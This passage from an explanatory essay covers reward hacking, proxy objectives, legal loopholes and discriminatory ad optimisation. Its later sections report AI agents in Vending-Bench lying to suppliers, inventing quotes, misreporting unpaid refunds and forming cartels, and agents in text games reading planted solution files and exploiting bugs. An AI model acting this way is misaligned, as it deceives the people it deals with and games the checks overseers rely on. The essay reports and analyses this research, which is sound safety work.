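where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Suppose that every pair interacts and the developers can afford two checks per tool. Five tools create 15 qualities, and evaluators can check 10 of them. Twenty tools create 210, and evaluators can check 40. With a hundred tools they can check 200 out of 5,050, or about 4 per cent.

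This result assumes that interacting pairs keep adding new qualities to check and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Both assumptions are plausible, but Wang and Huang report no experiments that test them. The calculation also counts all qualities equally. If most of the danger in a shop comes from connecting the customer database to the email tool, checking this one pair removes most of the danger but barely changes the coverage figure.

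Wang and Huang's further claim that hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage falls doesn't follow. If evaluators measure nothing, every quality has the weight (1 − λ)w, so the proportions are correct and the shop splits its effort five and five. Severity also doesn't have to rise before coverage reaches zero. At λ = 0.5, the owners lose 5 per cent of the best possible value when evaluators measure one of two equally valuable qualities. By the same formula, they lose 0.5 per cent when evaluators measure one of a hundred.

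They also argue that no single overall score could cover everything, because one number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But √x + √y is a single number, and a system that maximised it would find exactly the right split, so the hard part is measuring y.

### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

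J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is a policy's expected total true reward, and J₂ is its expected total proxy reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never has a lower expected true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's true reward form an unhackable pair. The robot might be indifferent to the kitchen, but the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

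This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 but a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the coin-tossing policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

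J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits discounted. Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that, starting from some policy, one can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. Then any two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards treats every policy as equal. So a useful proxy that is completely safe in this sense has to agree with the true reward on every comparison. Looking only at policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, and neither does looking only at policies that rarely act at random.

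Skalse and colleagues stated that if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts, the F values above, must not all lie on one line. A list of two policies shows why this condition is needed. A proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse them or treat them as equal, so it can't be both unhackable and usefully different. This minor correction leaves the main conclusions intact.

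Skalse and colleagues also studied simplifications, proxies that turn some of the true reward's preferences into ties and change nothing else. For a finite list of policies, a useful simplification exists whenever the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line and no two policies have the same true value. This offers some hope for systems with few options, such as one that picks among three discounts. But the designer can't know that a proxy is safe without knowing how the true reward ranks the options.

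A correct reward can fail in the same way if the system plans with an incorrect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if the policies include an open set, any simulator that ranks policies differently from the real world will prefer a worse policy to a better one somewhere, unless all policies are equal in one of the two. The size of the mistake depends on how far ahead the system looks. For rewards between 0 and 1, the simulator and the real world can't disagree by more than ε in opposite directions if

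1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

where γ is the discount factor and δ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state. If δ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, this limits serious reversals to about 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, the value Tmall used for daily pricing, the limit is about 10 out of 100. The allowance for error grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the maximum because the system plans ten times further ahead.

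These theorems don't show how likely a system is to find a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the disagreement is tiny or involves a policy that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They conclude that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that researchers need experiments to find out when hacking happens.

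### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early experiments of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward, which the agents never saw.

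The proxies contained three types of error. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. In a scope error, it measures only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

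| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
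| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

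In a well-known case, an RL agent controlled cars that were trying to merge onto a highway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. With 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, for example, if the car merges at 60 km/h and slows the others from 100 to 90, the average speed is about 89 km/h. If it stops and the others stay at 100, the average is about 95. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the car on the ramp never completes its journey.

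In the epidemic simulation, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent received test results each day and could tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. The proxy covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this behaviour as a failure because strict rules without a visible emergency may cause public unrest.

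In the insulin simulation, the proxy measured the risk of dangerous blood-sugar levels, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

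The traffic case is a clear failure, but whether the other two are failures depends on whose aims count as the true objective. The researchers chose that objective, and in those two cases a reasonable person could disagree with them. A health minister might welcome the early restrictions, and a patient with good insurance would probably choose the safer treatment.

Even fairly good proxies can fail like this. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs. It was clearly positive in most of their environments, yet agents still hacked some of these proxies. Training weakened the correlation, but it remained high. The highway merge with average speed is the most famous example but the least typical, as it was the only case they found with a negative correlation. The proxies with the highest correlations weren't hacked. A good correlation in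 a company's past data is therefore some reassurance, but those data come from policies that weren't yet optimising the metric hard. In the shop, for example, sales and true value rise together only until the split reaches five and five.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, agents penalised for shooting flew better as their networks grew. They shot less, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose too. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The other Riverraid proxy is more harmful than it appears in the table, because training for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

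Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot a hacking policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### Do more capable systems hack more?

Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they increased capability in other ways. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. Giving the epidemic agent more test results lowered the true reward slightly. This is good evidence that capability can make reward hacking worse under a fixed proxy, but it comes from four simulators and from agents much simpler than current language models.

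In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that reward hacking in language models gets worse as the models get smarter. They argue that a reward compresses many human aims into a simple score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a sound proof and a fabricated one may get the same score if only the final answer is checked. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. They expect capable models to move from superficial tricks, such as longer answers, to inventing reasoning, manipulating the judge and finally tampering with the tests. They present this as a hypothesis that would explain many known cases, and don't measure how often hacking occurs at each level of ability.

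The reasoning models that interfered with a chess program's software fit the last step of this progression, but their goal came from a prompt rather than from training.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a proxy objective that depends only on outcomes, as profit does. Under their conditions, such an agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want, whereas random behaviour is safe. In their example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, causing serious harm would take great skill. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted, so the grid would keep working much as before.

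Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, much as the shop does best when the shift towards sales stops halfway. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the agent maximises it perfectly, and neither is true of the commercial systems described earlier. The theorem is a reason to worry about much more capable agents, but it doesn't establish at what level of ability the danger begins.

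Comparing successive commercial models can't easily settle the question either, because developers change the rewards and the tests along with the models. If a newer model hacks less, it may have had a better reward. Wang and Huang suggest a cleaner test, in which researchers give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that its evaluators ignore.

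## What a reward-maximiser does with ambiguous rules

How much harm a profit reward does depends partly on the rules around it. Suppose the shop's system can write web pages, set prices and answer email. The law and the owners' instructions can leave four kinds of gap.

| Gap | Example in the shop | What profit favours | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague standard | The law bans "unfair" pressure, and the system could put a countdown clock on every offer | As much pressure as nobody punishes | A precise rule, or a person who judges doubtful cases |
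| Silence about a new case | No rule mentions charging more when a customer's phone battery is low | The surcharge | Someone with authority to extend the rules |
| A conflict between rules | The owners require a reply to every complaint but forbid emails to customers who have opted out | Whichever rule is cheaper to follow | An order of priority |
| A clear rule with weak enforcement | "Was €80", about a coat that never cost €80 | The false price | More inspections, or a block in the software |

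The law on false prices is already clear, so rewording it wouldn't stop the false price, even though people tend to call all of these cases ambiguity. The battery surcharge is a different problem, which more inspectors wouldn't solve.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he treats the level of detail as a separate matter. Lawmakers can write a crude or elaborate rule, and a court can draw crude or elaborate distinctions when it applies a standard.

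Rules usually cost more to create than standards, but standards cost more to use because each person has to work out what a court would think, and the court then has to judge what they did. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires.

This reasoning suggests that automation favours rules over standards. Suppose a lawyer charges €20 to judge one advertisement against a standard, and drafting a rule that software can check costs €40,000. The rule becomes cheaper after 2,000 advertisements, and a system could produce that many in a morning.

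But rules also forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. If lawmakers ban countdown clocks, a shrinking coloured bar would still be legal and would put the same pressure on customers. A system that tries thousands of page designs and keeps the ones that sell could arrive at the bar without intending to evade the law. A standard works better here, because a court can rule against both the bar and the clock.

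The court's judgment may come too late for the system to learn from it. Suppose the reward includes fines and a case takes 78 weeks. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, a €1,000 fine counts as €457 when the system acts, and with a factor of 0.9 it counts as 27 cents. To learn from the fine, the system would also have to connect it with a page it published a year and a half earlier.

### How people fill the gaps

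In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield ask why a gap in the instructions does less damage when the worker is human. They borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward counts boxes and includes nothing about vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

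She does this because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty. The implied terms protect her too, since she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. She can work out most of these terms by asking what her community would condemn.

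A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, or a general penalty for disturbing things, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe further cases that complicate this. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Designers can't list every such case. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), a later discussion of the argument, reports Hadfield's point that contracts which attempt this become complex and strange.

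Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot that can predict what the people around it would condemn and that treats predicted condemnation as a penalty, rather than one with a single community's values written into it. This is different from learning what its user prefers. The shop's owners might be delighted with the battery surcharge, but most other people wouldn't be.

They also borrow an idea from economics. When a contract can't cover an agent's most important decisions, it may be best to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the results of those decisions. The equivalent in AI is a broader reward. A system that labels photographs on a social network, for example, might also lose reward when the network gets bad publicity. This should help when misconduct eventually costs the firm money. It does little when the misconduct harms only outsiders or nobody finds out.

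A system trained from scratch, such as the hotel chain's discount policy, has nothing beyond its reward function to fill a gap in the rules. This is less true of a language model, which has learned a great deal from human writing about what people condemn. It can often predict that people would condemn an action, but that prediction may not change what it does.

### When a fine becomes a price

Suppose a false price brings in €100, the regulator detects 5 per cent of false prices, and the fine is €1,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × €1,000 = €50, so each breach yields an expected profit of €50. A system that maximises only profit will breach the rule every time. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above €2,000 or detect more than 10 per cent of breaches. If the fine arrives 78 weeks after the breach and the weekly discount factor is 0.99, the fine would have to exceed about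 €4,380 at the 5 per cent detection rate.

A learning system has to estimate the detection rate from experience. After 20 breaches there is a 36 per cent chance that it has never been fined, in which case breaking the rule appears to earn €100 with no risk. If the first breach brings a fine, the system records a loss of €900 and may not break the rule again for a long time. Two copies of the same system could therefore behave quite differently under the same law by chance.

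The calculation changes if the operator treats the rule as a constraint that allows no false prices. The false price would then not be an option, even if the gain rose to €100,000 or the chance of detection fell to 1 per cent.

This works only if the operator counts breaches rather than fines. If it allows one fine a year, the system can publish about twenty false prices a year and stay within the limit on average. The operator therefore needs its own record of breaches, including those the regulator never sees.

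Suppose the rule is a vague standard, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a court would call a particular countdown clock unfair. An operator who tolerates no risk would have to ban nearly every advertisement. If the operator instead allows risks of up to 30 per cent, the system will probably produce many clocks with a 29 per cent chance of being ruled unfair.

The size of a payment doesn't show whether it is a price or a penalty, and a reward based on profit counts both as costs. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre is content for them to pay and drive in, but it doesn't mean to sell permission to drive dangerously, even if the fine is the same amount as the charge.

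### Loopholes in tax and finance

*The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, extends the idea of computer hacking to laws and markets. Schneier defines a hack as a clever, unintended use of a system's rules that defeats their purpose and harms someone else. He compares the tax code to software because it takes facts about a person's finances and produces a tax bill. Its vulnerabilities are loopholes, which accountants already make a living by finding. Schneier expects AI to search for loopholes much faster and through more complicated combinations of rules, while legislatures would still need years to close each one.

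Some of this would be deliberate, but a system could also find a hack that nobody asked for. In 2015 regulators caught Volkswagen using software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only during it. Schneier imagines engineers asking an AI system to design software that gives the best performance and still passes the test. The system might find the same trick, and the engineers might not understand the design well enough to notice.

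He thought tax and finance would be vulnerable early because their rules are precise enough for a computer to process. He expected vaguer rules in other areas to give some protection for a while, because AI at the time needed its goals and rules stated formally. If so, writing clearer rules could also make them easier for AI to exploit. He also pointed out that legislators could use the same technology to look for loopholes in a bill before they pass it.

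Vagueness now gives much less protection, because language models can act on instructions in ordinary words. The game-playing agents that found loopholes their designers had missed also fit Schneier's prediction. But success in games is only weak evidence about tax, because a game gives its result within minutes, while a court may not test a tax scheme for years, and simulated businesses are a closer comparison.

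### Language models in charge of a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run the best-known experiments of this kind. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. A language model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It emails wholesalers, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and simulated customers buy less as prices rise. The score is the cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

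The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the task for five hours made $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and its worst was $476. Most of the trouble in these early runs was incompetence. For example, the simulation ends early if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. In one run Sonnet misread this as ten days without sales, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the fee.

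Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer tests, set in online shops and a supermarket, that also score agents mainly on money, and warns that it is hard to tell from a final total why an agent did well. Somebody has to read an agent's messages to find out how it made its money.

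Andon Labs found a good deal of dishonesty when it read the records of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes the company's report, the prompt told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it earned $8,017.59. The model got a 40 per cent price cut from one supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal, exclusive customer. It quoted rival offers that appeared nowhere in the simulation. In its review of the year, it listed refunds it had not paid among its successes. In the Arena, it persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, which competition law generally forbids. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the model sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors who were desperate for stock.

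Later models didn't improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* states that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all lied about paying refunds, formed cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 behaved worse again, inventing a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

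TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers the next model. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, the model's developer, is more favourable and reports no new concerning alignment properties. The two accounts are compatible because lying to suppliers was not a new behaviour.

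Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but its honesty may not be the reason. On its highest setting, it used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often, so it may have earned less because it lost more information. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own product, but if he is right, an agent can win in this market without cheating.

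A real shop produced the opposite problem. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to generate profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, including web search, a notebook, control over prices and a chat channel to its customers. Claude lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that it promised refunds and never processed them, though this looks more like confusion than strategy.

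Project Vend used an older model, a milder prompt and real customers, so it can't show which of these caused the difference. Real trials have also been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines and a little over $14,000 in total sales. The evidence of cartels comes from simulations.

### Did the agents take it for a game?

Andon Labs prompted these agents to make money rather than training them on profit, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what agents would learn from a profit reward. The instruction was also ambiguous, since "do whatever it takes" could mean using any lawful business practice or doing anything at all.

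Bluffing in a game is also reasonable. An honest person can hide their plans in Diplomacy, and no real customer lost a refund in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs found signs that Opus 4.8 had identified the test as a simulation. When the model did hold back, it tended to mention the risk of a penalty rather than ethics, as one would expect from a system that weighs the penalty for breaking a law against the gain.

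Other messages are harder to excuse. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In one case it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. A player who thought the law didn't apply would not need a cover story, but the models may still have been playing the part of a crooked shopkeeper who would use one.

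This should give an owner little comfort, because a model that lies only when it thinks it is in a simulation will lie to a real supplier whenever it mistakes a real shop for a simulated one. A shop that consists of emails and a price list looks much the same in both cases. A more informative experiment would keep the task fixed and change what the prompt forbids.

### What agents do when the instructions are silent

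In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. Agents played simple text games, such as Wordle, with access to a mock set of computer files in which the researchers had planted opportunities to cheat. Software recorded each time an agent used one of these opportunities. The researchers described the game in the prompts but deliberately left out what the agent could do with the files. Twelve models played 21 games, in runs of three games each.

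| Planted opportunity | What the instructions covered | Runs in which agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| A file with the solution | Nothing about reading other files | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's software | Often a rule against the move that the bug allowed | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | Nothing about reading other files | 17.5% |
| A file that inserts text into what the opponent sees | Nothing about editing it | 3.8% |

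The bug in Tower of Hanoi, for example, let the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the puzzle's rules forbid. On average, agents exploited these bugs more often than they exploited the lack of rules about files. This doesn't prove that clear rules with weak enforcement are the bigger problem, because the games differed, some bugs were easy to find, and a weak model can trigger a bug by accident.

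In Wordle, a bug filled in the missing letters of any guess that was too short. One Gemini model decided not to use the bug because short guesses broke the rules, but it then looked for where the secret word was stored, treating the lack of a rule against this as permission.

The averages ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour in one situation did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. GLM-5.1, for example, read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but the solution file in 10 per cent.

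Roth and colleagues also tested how circumstances affected cheating in five models. Models mostly cheated more as the games got harder, for instance when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. They cheated less when the solution was harder to find. One would expect both results if the models weigh the gain from cheating against the effort. Telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but not to zero. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less under pressure. In longer runs, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

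Not everything the software flagged is clearly cheating. In the easiest version of the Wordle test, the prompt told the agent where the solution file was. Qwen and Kimi read the file every time in that version, but never in the harder ones. A person who is told where the answers are might well assume they are allowed to look. Roth and colleagues cite the models' own reasoning as evidence of cheating. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote that it could cheat by ignoring the rules. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always establish intent, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

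In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### Should AI agents have to obey the law?

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Within the law, an agent would still serve its owner loyally. They worry that merely obedient agents could become what they call AI henchmen, because such agents lack the conscience and fear of prison that may lead a human official to refuse a criminal order.

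Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is out of date because language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, a change they compare to the invention of corporate personhood. They focus on core parts of criminal and constitutional law and present the idea as a research programme.

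The proposal is attractive for clear rules with weak enforcement. The shop's agent would again treat the rule behind the fine as a limit, and would refuse to publish the false price however rarely the regulator checks. But an agent can understand a law and still break it, as Opus 5 showed with the Sherman Act. This is a reason to train agents better and test them, and it doesn't count against the aim.

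Vague laws are a more basic problem. An agent would be useless if it refused whenever some court might object, but it would behave like an aggressive lawyer if it acted whenever it had an arguable defence. Somebody has to choose a level of legal risk between these extremes, and the owner is poorly placed to do so because they profit from the risk.

The proposal also doesn't address cases where the law is silent. The battery surcharge and Schneier's tax schemes stay legal until somebody bans them. A strictly law-abiding agent with a profit goal would have a strong reason to look for loopholes like these, because it can't make money illegally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot would do better here if it could actually predict what a community condemns, but communities disagree, while a court can at least settle the matter.

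Some laws are also bad, and people sometimes break good ones for good reasons, as when a driver speeds to reach a hospital. Limiting the duty to core laws reduces this problem in a democracy. But in a dictatorship, the criminal law may well forbid criticism of the government, and an agent that strictly enforced or obeyed it would make matters worse.

Finally, many offences depend on intent. If a pricing policy learns to use false discounts by trial and error, it is unclear who, if anyone, intended the deception. Such a policy also can't interpret statutes, so its developers have to build in the legal limits.

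## Discrimination from an objective that never mentions groups

A shop that tells a platform to show its job advertisement only to men breaks a fairly clear rule. But a system can produce almost the same audience without anyone choosing it, because women can cost more to reach than men.

### A job advertisement and €300

Suppose the shop wants to hire a manager and gives an RL system €300 to spend on advertising the job. The reward is the number of clicks. Women and men are equally interested, and 2 per cent of each group click on the advertisement when they see it. Showing it to a woman costs €1.50 and to a man €1.00, because other companies bid more to reach women.

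| Plan | Women reached | Men reached | Total views | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest views only | 0 | 300 | 300 | 6 |
| Same budget for each sex | 100 | 150 | 250 | 5 |
| Same exposure for each sex | 120 | 120 | 240 | 4.8 |

The system learns to show the advertisement only to men. Showing it equally to men and women would lose 1.2 clicks, a fifth of the total, and the reward has no term to offset that loss. This happens even though nobody involved is hostile to women or chose to target the advertisement by sex.

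Even if a view by a woman cost €1.01, the system would still reach no women, though equal exposure would lose only 0.03 clicks. Women would have to click one and a half times as often as men to make up for the original price gap. In a real market, the cheapest views run out and prices rise as an advertiser buys more of them, so we should expect the system to reach fewer women than men rather than no women at all. A system that stops reaching women also stops learning how they respond, which is a separate source of bias.

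An ad-bidding system can discriminate without data on gender. If it bids €1.20 for every view, and competing bids are below that for men but above it for women, only men will see the ad.

### Evidence from real advertisements

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and set it to reach both sexes. Facebook showed it to over 20 per cent more men than women. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that other advertisers pay more to reach younger women and so outbid the careers campaign. They found a similar pattern on other large platforms.

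Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements and separated two causes. The first was again price. They ran identical advertisements for the same audience and changed only the budget. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people reached with very low budgets and under 45 per cent with high budgets.

The second cause was the platform's prediction of who would be interested in each advertisement. With the same targeting, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80 per cent male, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90 per cent female. Ali and colleagues then made the images more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed with the image. Users couldn't have been reacting to images they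 couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified each image and predicted its audience.

Small differences in such predictions can have large effects. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's parent company, Meta, uses to rank advertisements in an auction:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

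Suppose the shop bids €50 per click, the quality score is 0.1, and the software predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women will click. The job advertisement is then worth 1.10 for a male viewer and 0.85 for a female viewer. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.00 for everyone, every man sees the job advertisement and no woman does, even though the software predicts that women are only a quarter less likely to click.

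Ali and colleagues also tested job and housing advertisements, in which American law forbids discrimination. Although the job advertisements all used the same targeting, those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier advertisements and 75 per cent Black for taxi company advertisements. Two housing advertisements with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that were over 72 per cent Black and about 51 per cent Black.

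These job figures are the most extreme cases, and Ali and colleagues say that their results describe only their own advertisements. They also worked from outside the company and couldn't see which learning methods it used. So the experiments are strong evidence that optimising for clicks can skew who sees an opportunity, but they don't isolate the effect of RL.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

An objective that is a poor proxy can also lead to discrimination without an auction. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors studied a commercial program for American hospitals. The program gave each patient a risk score, and hospitals offered extra care to those with the highest scores. It was a predictor trained on past records, not an RL system, and it did not use race as an input.

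The program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The cost predictions were reasonably accurate for both groups, so Black patients received lower scores than equally ill white patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

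An RL system rewarded for cutting the cost of care would have the same fault and would act on it directly. The hospital case had a fairly simple solution because researchers could measure illness and use it in place of cost. In the job advertisement case, the clicks are real and correctly counted, so a better measure of clicks would not change the skew.

### How Meta used RL as a repair

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its targeting tools and delivery algorithms for housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The two sides settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies wrongdoing and the court makes no finding of liability, so *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) overstates the outcome when it says the department found a violation. Meta paid a penalty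 of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

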